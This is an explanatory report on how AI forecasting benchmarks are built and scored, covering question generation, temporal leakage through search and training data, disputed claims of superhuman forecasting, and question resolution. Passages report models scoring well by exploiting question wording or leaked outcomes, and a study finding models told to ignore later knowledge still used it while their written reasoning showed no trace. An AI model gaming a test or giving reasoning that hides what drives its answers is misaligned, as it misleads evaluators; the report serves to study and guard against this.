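Writing questions by hand limits their number. A FutureEval season lasts about four months and has 300 to 500 questions, whereas ForecastBench issues 500 every two weeks, although many of its templates recur. It also makes the benchmark depend on what a small group of writers considers important. Metaculus fully automates question writing and resolution for MiniBench, a two-week tournament of about 60 questions where speed matters more.

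### Working backwards from the news

News articles offer an almost unlimited supply of subjects for questions. In 2025 Dai, Teehan and Ren used language models to turn articles into questions that someone could supposedly have asked before the events, together with the answers. This suits backtests, because the builder knows every answer immediately. But journalists mostly report things that happened. They may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but they will rarely report that schools in Washington are staying open.

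The resulting questions can be extremely specific. Paleka and colleagues quote one about whether someone will discover a body in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, and another about whether an apple juice recall will grow to 133,500 cases, both of which resolved yes. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this is subjective.

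Good forecasters score badly on such questions. Before the event, a sensible person would have put the chance of a body in a trash can on that block at well below one in a thousand, and so received a Brier score close to 1, the worst possible. Someone who realised that the question must have come from an article could have answered 0.95 and scored 0.0025.

Generating questions from later articles also leaves out some events. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model given later articles is unlikely to generate a question about the company's revenue that autumn. That question would have been fair in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

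A partial remedy is to alter some details of each question so that the new version resolves the opposite way. This corrects the excess of yes answers, but both versions are still overly specific.

### The shortcut test

Paleka and colleagues measured how well a system could answer questions from their wording alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to pick the answers to earlier questions, then tested it on later ones. It had no search engine or documents. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

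| Questions | Expected by chance | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News-generated, four options (Dai and colleagues) | 25% | up to 80% |
| News-generated, four options, with a newer model and better prompts | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 50% | 55% |

The two 55% figures mean very different things, because 55% is more than double what guessing would achieve with four options but only slightly better than guessing with two. Rewriting the news questions with a newer model therefore helped, but left a large fault in place.

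DeBERTa could not look up or reason out what had happened in Detroit, so it must have learned which kinds of wording go with correct answers. The test doesn't prove that larger models use the same cues, but a score of 80% on these questions is no evidence that a model can forecast, because a program with no knowledge of the events can score equally well.

The small advantage on the platform questions is harder to interpret. Some wordings describe events that rarely happen, such as a dramatic change just before a deadline, and a competent forecaster would also take that rarity into account. A builder who runs this test should worry about a large gap above chance but not expect to eliminate the gap entirely.

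Paleka's co-authors Goel and Geiping have since worked on generating questions from news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a fully automated process to turn daily news into questions for training forecasting models. Flawed questions do more damage in training than in a test because the model may learn to exploit the flaws.

### An automated pipeline for future events

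Articles can also be sources for questions about events that haven't happened yet. These questions can't reveal their answers, because the answers didn't exist when the articles were published. In autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues built a pipeline that writes questions this way, using agents that search the web at nearly every stage.

The pipeline starts with seeds, which are pieces of text that provide a subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models tend to repeat themselves, choose topics that are too broad, or get current events wrong.

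An agent reads each seed, does some research, and proposes up to seven rough questions. The research is essential because in earlier experiments without it, models asked questions such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when the agency had already moved it to 2026. This stage produced 14,073 rough questions.

Another agent rewrites each rough question, adding a background section, defined terms, dates and a source for the answer. Four more agents then check it. One judges whether better research and judgment should lead to a better forecast, one looks for ambiguity, and one considers whether an agent will be able to find the answer. A question must get the top rating from all three. The fourth makes a quick forecast to identify trivial questions. Bosse and colleagues planned to remove questions forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

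Finally, the software groups similar questions and a language model removes duplicates. Of the 14,073 questions, 1,499 (about 11%) remained. The approach depends on questions being easier to check than to write, so that a system that writes mostly mediocre questions can still deliver good ones.

Bosse and colleagues' rules for a good question would exclude much of what ForecastBench's templates produce. They reject questions on whether a share price will exceed some level, because nobody should expect to beat an efficient market consistently. ForecastBench has hundreds of questions about share prices, drawn from Yahoo! Finance. Bosse and colleagues also discourage questions that a forecaster can answer from a base rate alone.

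### Repairing a bad question

One of the examples in the instructions to the rewriting agent is "Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?" It sounds clear, but it leaves open whether a video call counts, or a handshake at a summit. It has no start date, no time zone and no source. Following the rules, a writer could turn it into this:

> **Will Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky meet in person between 15 October and 31 December 2025 (UTC)?** This resolves yes if both men take part in a conversation in the same room, with or without other people present. Phone and video calls do not count, and neither does attending the same event without speaking. At least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse must report the meeting by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2025. Otherwise the question resolves no.

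The background section would include when the two last met and what each government had recently said about talks. The question can safely name several news agencies, because all of them would cover such a meeting. Another example in the instructions is a question about global investment in AI "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". That wording is unsafe, because such a report might not appear before the deadline.

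The new version may still break Bosse and colleagues' rule that reasonable forecasts should fall between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. The writer can move the threshold in a numerical question, but a question about whether a meeting will take place has no threshold to move. If the meeting looks very unlikely, the writer could ask whether the two foreign ministers will meet instead. That might be a better test of forecasting, but it is no longer what the client wanted to know. The agent's instructions put the quality of the question ahead of faithfulness to the original, which is sensible for a benchmark but less so for someone who has a decision to make.

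### How well the pipeline worked

After filters had removed nearly nine in ten questions, outside forecasters rated a sample of 149 of those that remained. They accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

An expert also tried to resolve 100 of the questions by hand and found that three had no valid answer, so they had to be annulled, or withdrawn. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of data, and in the other two the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary figures. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% and compare it with about 8% on Metaculus. Their interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, however, so the pipeline may be no better than Metaculus on this measure. (They checked the accuracy of the automated resolutions separately.)

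Two further results suggest that ability and effort improve forecasts on these questions. Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same company. On a random sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when the model also received research and forecasts on three to five related subquestions. The improvement held in 94.4% of resamples of the data, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out chance.

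The questions still follow a pattern. Many ask whether, within the next three months, a large institution will do something it has announced, and these almost always resolve no because institutions are slow. They lean towards no, unlike questions written backwards from the news, which lean towards yes. The models had not fully adjusted for this, and their average forecasts were between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened. That the European Union rarely meets its deadlines is real knowledge about the world, but learning this one fact could improve a model's score on many questions at once.

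Bosse and colleagues also wanted the questions to be independent of one another. To check for variety, they sorted the questions into 12 topics and had GPT-5.2 compare 15 random pairs from each. It rated 70% of the pairs completely different and found no duplicates. But the largest topic has 337 questions, which make 56,616 possible pairs, so a sample of 15 would almost certainly miss a few dozen duplicates.

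Questions can also be linked without being duplicates. One asked whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would fly a second orbital mission by the end of 2025, and another asked whether it would launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission in the same period, so a single launch could settle both. Four published examples concern the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season: the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes, the total storm energy, and whether the US weather agency would call the season above normal. A forecaster who was right about the season would probably do well on all four, so the set's 1,499 questions amount to fewer than 1,499 independent tests of skill.

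## Keeping the answers out of reach

Even a well-written question no longer tests forecasting once the forecaster can find out what happened. Live tests prevent this but are slow. If questions run for about ten weeks, like those of Bosse and colleagues, a developer who waits for results before each change to an agent can try only about five versions a year.

Researchers usually rely on backtests, which ask about events that have already happened and so can be scored the same day. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting agents, distinguishes leakage through the material a system receives, such as a web page edited after the forecast date, from leakage through what the model learned in training. The choice of questions can also give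 answers away, even to a model with no search tool and no memory of the events.

### Answers that follow from the question

In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the question is faulty in a backtest run in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. Given that the question has resolved, a model can infer "no" without any information about her health.

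A distant deadline can also reveal that the answer is "yes". Halawi and colleagues built a 2024 dataset from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could not resolve as "no" until 2036, so its presence in the dataset means the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset of questions that had resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for someone who knew that date.

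Suppose a model that would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.20 on the faulty questions exploits the faults to answer them perfectly. Its average score would improve by 0.0076 on the first dataset and by 0.02 on the second, and the latter is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters on ForecastBench. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model exploited these faults, but the faults could change the result of a comparison when scores differ by only one or two hundredths of a point.

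The remedy is to keep a question only if the builder could have confirmed the answer by the day of the test, whichever answer turned out to be correct. Selecting questions by deadline instead of by resolution date achieves this but leaves fewer questions. It does not help with questions written from later news reports, which tend to be about events that happened.

### Search results from the future

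An agent in a backtest has to search for evidence, and many researchers have used search engines' date filters to hide later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested two of these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers set the filter to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then rated each page from 0 (no useful information from after that day) to 4 (reveals the answer).

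| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 (strong evidence of the answer) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 (reveals the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings matched human ratings on 76.1% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

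Many pages leak later information because their owners keep editing them. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that was unchanged except for a box of related articles, which now mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't solve the problem, because a page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer through what it leaves out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 and included no war, which largely settled whether there would be one by 2024.

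El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Given only clean pages, the model scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244) or as always answering 0.5. Given only the pages rated 3 or 4, fewer than five per question on average, it scored 0.108. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers picked questions with known leaks and removed the dozens of harmless pages that an agent would normally also see.

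Even if no page were ever edited, a search engine would still rank old pages with today's algorithm, which may reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, the top results concerned US politics. One had the wrong date. Another explained the Electoral College, an odd match for that date without knowledge of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 favoured articles about conflict in the Middle East, while a search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, showed no such slant. These examples are suggestive but not conclusive, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2019 for comparison.

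Gwern Branwen explained why this matters for forecasting in a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 LessWrong post. If Israel attacks Iran, older articles that predicted an attack will tend to rise in search rankings and those that predicted peace to fall. A model that reads only the top results will then appear to have foreseen the attack.

Data series also change after publication. The energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 could easily give the forecaster corrected accounts that no investor had at the time.

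### How much gets past a filter

A builder can have a language model read every search result and discard those with information from after the forecast date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a test of one such filter on 2,272 results. According to a second model that checked its decisions, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also discarded 577 clean results, or 30% of the clean results. Missed leaks raise an agent's score and lost evidence lowers it, so it is hard to tell whether the final score is too high or too low.

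Filters can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is, as Paleka and colleagues describe. Suppose an article pointed towards the wrong outcome on the forecast date and its editors later corrected it. The filter removes the article because of the correction, so the agent never sees the original version, which might have misled it in a live test.

*OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtests, includes an audit of 10,000 search results that had already passed its filter. A language model labelled 137 of them as leaks. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others, which gives a rate of 1.37%. (Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with about 30 more leaks among the remaining results.)

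The share of questions with a leak is more informative about a backtest than the share of results with one, because an agent may read dozens of results for each question. If every result independently had a 1.37% chance of leaking, an agent that read 50 results per question would meet at least one leak on about half of its questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the actual share would be lower. In the audit of the 2,272 results, the second model flagged at least one result for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%.

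### What the model already knows

Even without a search tool, a model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be wrong. They don't intend it as a guarantee to test designers that the model knows nothing about those events.

Paleka and colleagues give an example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it knew of no specific meeting. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This does not quite prove that its training data extended into November, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. GPT-4o could also state that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the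 US House of Representatives, which happened in late October 2023 and was the subject of a Metaculus question.

A stated cutoff can be too early, because later stages of training and the standing instructions companies add to their chat products can both contain newer information. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 when the model's cutoff was November 2024. A stated cutoff can also be too late. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of the open model OLMo-2 for documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The latest dated from 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff.

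*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that may know an outcome can forecast as if they didn't when told to. The study used nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model could have learned the answers, and 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have. The researchers told the models to use only what anyone could have known before 1 January 2023. A model that followed this instruction should have done about equally well on both groups of questions.

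The models had done much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

The newer questions might have been harder. To check this, the researchers looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.23, so difficulty can't explain the whole gap.

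Inspecting a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the leak. When the models had to reason step by step under the same instruction, those trained for reasoning kept their text free of later events 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the others. But the models trained for reasoning had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 Brier points against 0.067. A builder who searched the reasoning for references to later events could easily approve a badly contaminated test.

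### Claims of human-level forecasting

These faults matter most when a backtest is the evidence for a striking claim. In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. On 177 past events from Metaculus, it was 87.7% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. They took October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data and restricted the bot's searches to articles from before a certain date.

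A LessWrong reader tested the date restriction on one of the researchers' examples, an Israeli attack on Iran. With Google limited to results from before October 2023, the first result was an article dated August 2022 that included updates from April 2024. The hidden date tags that the bot's code checked also dated the article to 2022. Danny Halawi, a co-author of ForecastBench, then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who always answers 0.5.

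FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* adds that the bot beat the crowd only after Phan and colleagues applied a statistical adjustment to the bot's forecasts but not to the crowd's. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would have made much of its work obsolete. FutureSearch found related problems in other papers from 2024. One of these papers compared the Manifold crowd's forecasts from 15 April 2024 with forecasts that a model made later, and relied on Google's date filter to keep the model from seeing what had happened in between.

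Halawi published the replication as a thread on social media, and at least one LessWrong reader wanted someone else to repeat it. The replication doesn't prove that leakage produced the original result, because it used different questions. But a forecaster with the claimed ability should have matched the crowd on the newer questions, and the bot didn't. AI forecasters have improved greatly since then, and the parity with superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 came from a live test.

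The investment firm Bridgewater made a more careful claim for its AIA Forecaster (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, *AIA Forecaster*, 2025). Several agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent tries to resolve their disagreements. A final statistical step moves the probability away from 0.5. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111, a difference that was not statistically significant. The superforecasters had answered before the events, while the system answered afterwards with restricted search.

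Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag search results that seemed to contain later information, then examined 502 results by hand. They found 25 leaks, 16 of which the model had flagged, and estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked. They tested the effect on a version of the system without the supervisor or the final adjustment, which scored 0.1159. The score changed to 0.1161 when they removed every flagged response, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on any question with five or more flags.

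Both changes are much smaller than the difference of 0.0034 between the full system and the superforecasters. However, both checks depend on flags that missed more than a third of the leaks in the manual sample. Even a low leak rate can change a score considerably. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, an average of 2.6 out of roughly 100 pages per question revealed the answer, and those pages alone lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.13. A few ForecastBench questions also have deadlines decades away but resolve as soon as an event occurs. If a system had information that one of these questions had resolved early, it could infer the answer.

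A live test avoids all these doubts, and Alur and colleagues ran one in August 2025. The system forecast open prediction markets over seven nights, and 64 of the markets had closed by 26 August. It scored 0.1002 on these, compared with 0.1111 for market prices, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate. Without search the system scored 0.3609, far worse than always answering 0.5, so its good result clearly depended on current news. The live test included no superforecasters and only markets that closed within eleven days, so it is decent evidence of short-range skill, but the claim of parity with superforecasters still depends on the backtest.

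### Measuring leakage and adjusting for it

A common way to look for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026; Stadie also worked on the AIA Forecaster) shows that this check can't be trusted. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd.

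An auditor would have wrongly accused all four models of leakage. They knew more about the world close to their cutoffs, such as who was in office and which negotiations were under way, and using that knowledge is legitimate. An auditor could also wrongly clear a model, because similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's backtest scores, however many there are, can't separate skill, recent background knowledge and leakage. For example, a measured Brier score of 0.11 is, from the scores alone, compatible with any inflation from zero to 0.89.

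They also propose a simple model of what leakage does to a forecast:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here H is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (1 or 0), and w is the weight of the leaked information. The leak shrinks the forecast's distance from the outcome by a factor of 1 − w, so its Brier score shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3 and the event happens, which gives a score of 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.65 and the score falls by 75%, to 0.12. Even w = 0.3 cuts the score by 51%, so a vague memory of the outcome can have more than half the effect of a perfect one. Leaks lower the score most when the outcome is surprising, because an honest forecast of 0.95 for an event that happens already scores close to zero.

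To measure leakage, an evaluator needs a reference point. One option is the model's training cutoff. Background knowledge should become outdated gradually for questions past the cutoff, while memory of outcomes stops abruptly, so a sudden rise in error there suggests leakage. Another option is a second model that is known not to have seen the period's outcomes and whose background knowledge ages similarly. If the first model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 from the earlier period to the later one and the second model's worsens by 0.02, the remaining 0.03 is the estimated leakage. The evaluator adds it to the measured score, so a backtest result of 0.11 becomes an adjusted 0.14.

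Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by deliberately putting answers in training data. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments), except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64. One document improved the score of the copy given the outcomes by about 0.01, sixteen improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With no documents, the copies performed about equally. With 64, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest.

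The method based on the cutoff showed a jump of 0.052 in the leaking copy, though the true average inflation was only 0.024. Much of the difference arose because most planted outcomes were "no", so the leaking copy learned to lean towards "no". This hurt its forecasts on later questions and made its earlier ones look better by comparison. The jump is therefore more reliable for detecting leakage than for measuring it.

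The results for commercial models are mixed. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 at their own cutoffs when they compared them with two other companies' models. But the test could not reliably detect jumps smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, and much smaller differences decide many comparisons between AI systems and people. When they instead compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made live on ForecastBench, it showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The size of this effect is uncertain because only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff and the first comparison had given 0.034. Zhang and Stadie treat the jump as a sign of leakage and do not convert it into an adjusted score.

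Arunkumar and colleagues measured memory more directly. They gave various models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. Their tests included ChronoGPT, a family of models with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each version was trained only on text from before the end of its year, so it cannot have memorized later outcomes. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5, but models that could not have known the outcomes scored as high as 0.64, apparently because they associated certain periods with strong growth.

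An auditor who compared a suspect model with chance would therefore see memory where there was none. Six of seven modern open models did show signs of memory when compared with ChronoGPT versions that could not know the answers. Whether this memory helps them forecast is unclear. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the models to help estimate current economic growth from the Federal Reserve's documents, memory appeared to reduce the forecast error by a few percent. With only 50 quarters of data, their test could not reliably detect a reduction smaller than 8.8%.

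### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only questions whose every answer was checkable by the test date | Inference from the fact of resolution | Leaks through search and memory |
| Archive of pages saved before the outcome | Later edits, sidebars and false dates | Rankings, if a current search engine orders the pages |
| Old or very simple search method | Rankings shaped by later events | Poorer evidence than a working agent would find |
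| Buffer of a few months after the cutoff | Cutoffs that are slightly too early | Few usable questions |
| Model trained only on older text | Memory of outcomes | The model is too weak to represent current ones |
| Live test | All of the above | Weeks or months of waiting |

FutureSearch's Bench to the Future uses a frozen archive of web pages saved before the questions resolved. When an agent searches, Google ranks the results as usual, but the agent receives only pages from the archive. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this approach but note that the ranking still reflects what people consider relevant today. They did not test how much bias that leaves. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a method that uses no information about later events, such as one based only on how often the search words occur. An archive also limits an agent to pages that somebody thought to save, so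 the results may understate how well an inventive searcher would do.

The model's release date is the safest boundary for preventing it from answering from memory. If the developer doesn't change the model after release, it can't have learned about anything later. Starting a few months after the stated training cutoff is less strict but usually leaves more questions. Models trained only on older text have about 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is very small by current standards. They are useful for comparison, as in the work of Arunkumar and colleagues, but their scores are little guide to what a leading model can do.

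A live test prevents data leakage because its questions concern the future. In the LessWrong discussion of FiveThirtyNine, someone from Metaculus wrote that its tournament had completely solved leakage, though another reader thought "solved" was an odd word for a problem that questions about the future don't have. An agent can still copy the crowd's forecast, as it can on ForecastBench. A live test also leaves a record of forecasts made before the answers were known, which Zhang and Stadie used to get a clean comparison for GPT-5.5. It makes sense to develop a system with backtests but base any claim about its ability on a live test, which is close to what Paleka and colleagues recommend.

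### The shrinking window

Backtests are becoming harder to run on the newest models. A fair question has to open after the model's cutoff and resolve before the day of the test. Developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves less time for questions to open and resolve. Comparing several models is harder still, because every question must open after the latest of their cutoffs.

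GPT-5.5 has a cutoff of December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 a cutoff of January 2026. A comparison on 1 June 2026, with a three-month buffer after the later cutoff, could use only questions that opened and resolved in May. There would be few of these, so the scores would be noisy, and none would have a horizon longer than a month. Skill at such short range may not carry over to forecasts a year ahead. If developers began to update their models continuously, there might be no usable questions left.

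One advantage of recent questions is that people have had less time to edit the relevant pages. In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

### A checklist for judging a backtest

1. Had every question's deadline passed by the day of the test? If not, a system may be able to infer some answers from the fact that the questions had resolved.
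2. Did someone write the questions before the events? If a model wrote them later from news reports, look for a test of how well a system can do from the wording alone.
3. Do all the forecast dates fall after the latest cutoff of any model in the test, with a buffer of a few months? A forecast date after the models' release is better still.
4. Did the evaluators tell a model to ignore what it knew? If the test depends on that instruction, its scores are not evidence of forecasting skill.
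5. Did the agent search an archive that someone saved before the outcomes, or the current web with a date filter? A date filter alone is not enough. With an archive, check what ranked the pages.
6. Did people examine a sample of the search results, including ones that the automatic filter had passed? Look for the share of questions with at least one leak as well as the share of results.
7. Does the system keep its advantage when the evaluators drop every question with a suspected leak?
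8. If the evaluators report no leakage, how small a leak could they have detected? A test that can find only an inflation of 0.05 cannot support a claimed advantage of 0.003.
9. Has anyone repeated the result in a live test, with enough questions and against the same human forecasters?

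## Deciding what happened

A forecast can be scored only after someone has declared the outcome, which in the earlier example is whether the CDC reported at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by 31 December. Declaring the outcome is usually quick, but some questions need an hour of research and a few turn out to have no answer.

On Metaculus, only its administrators can resolve a question. They follow the written resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. If the criteria conflict with the background section, the criteria override it. If the CDC's page shows 2,300 cases at the deadline, the administrator records a yes.

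Suppose instead that the count is 1,990 on 31 December and rises to 2,030 in January as late reports arrive. The wording suggests the answer is no, because the CDC had not reported 2,000 cases by the deadline. Metaculus would change a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time, and some questions provide for a second resolution, for example if the first call of an election proves mistaken. ForecastBench, by contrast, always uses the latest data for its dataset questions, as Karger and colleagues explain, so a revision can change an outcome, and everyone's score, long after the deadline. This brings the outcome closer to the truth, but it can penalise someone who correctly predicted the figure first published.

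The source may also disappear, in which case Metaculus's administrators look for an equivalent unless the question accepts only the named source. They have to work out whether the question is about an event or a particular organisation's account of it. This distinction caused problems for the question about a North Korean missile launch, which required confirmation from the US Department of Defense.

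If forecasters notice a gap in the wording while a question is open, Metaculus administrators can clarify it. They are more willing to do so early on, since changing the meaning is unfair to people who have already forecast. For questions that may be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council in advance. This is a person or group whose judgment decides how the question resolves.

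### Annulled questions

Metaculus doesn't score questions that have no fair answer. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. For example, one question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 that explained its news feed recommendations. The question's author didn't know that Facebook already had such a feature when the question opened. Metaculus resolved that question as ambiguous, but it has had a separate category for annulment only since April 2023.

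Annulling an ambiguous question is fair to the forecasters, because careful people can read the same criteria differently, and forcing an answer would penalise some of them for a reasonable reading. But it can bias the set of questions that remain. Metaculus warns about questions that have a clear route to yes but none to no. Suppose a benchmark has 100 of these, and the event happens in 30 cases. Those 30 resolve yes, and the organisers annul the other 70. A forecaster who correctly said 0.3 every time gets a Brier score of 0.49 on every question that counts, while someone who said 0.99 gets 0.0001 (lower is better).

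A milder version of the problem is harder to notice. Let p be the probability of the event, a the chance that the question survives if the event happens, and b the chance that it survives if the event does not. Among the questions that survive, the share that resolve yes is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.3, a = 1 and b = 0.8, this comes to 0.35, which is the best forecast for the benchmark even though the true probability is 0.3. If a and b are equal, annulment does not create this gap.

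Annulment may also remove the effects of surprising events. The US government shutdown led to one of the annulments in the sample from Bosse and colleagues, so a forecaster who foresaw the shutdown and its effect on the figures would get no credit. Organisers can check for these biases by publishing the annulled questions with the reasons and comparing forecasts on them with forecasts on the rest.

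### Disputes on a real-money market

Once a platform resolves a market question, ForecastBench uses that resolution as the ground truth. For Polymarket questions, the resolution comes from a procedure designed to settle bets.

Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the two sides present evidence for a day or two, and then the holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. A disputed market takes four to six days in all. (Polymarket settles its bets on short-term price movements automatically from a data feed, which leaves nothing to vote on.)

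*The Market Resolution Process*, a guide to Polymarket, describes these steps to explain how a market on the Astros and the Dodgers, two baseball teams, ended with the wrong outcome. Even a result as clear as a baseball score can be recorded incorrectly, because the procedure depends on somebody being available to object to a wrong proposal, and a proposal that nobody challenges becomes final after two hours. This kind of error is probably more common in small markets, because fewer people have a reason to watch them.

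Large markets can fail because of their wording. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over whether an Iran peace deal had taken place. The negotiators had reached an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" peace. On a strict reading, an interim agreement does not qualify. A more generous reader could say that few peace agreements are certain to last and that this was the deal everyone had been betting on. The market was still unresolved in mid-June 2026. Polymarket can clarify the rules of an open market, but it is not allowed to change the basic intent of the question, and the traders disagreed about what that intent was.

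A forecaster who had given such a deal a probability of 0.8 would score 0.04 if the voters chose yes and 0.64 if they chose no. The difference depends on how token holders, who may have money on the result, interpret one word, and has little to do with foresight about Iran. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket has repeatedly had mistaken or controversial resolutions. A benchmark that imports Polymarket's questions could have a person review every disputed market before scoring it, which would not take long because most markets resolve without a dispute.

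### Automated resolution

Benchmarks with their own questions can't use a platform's answers. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes, and up to 55, to resolve a question carefully. At the average rate, resolving all 1,499 of their questions would have taken about 325 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work.

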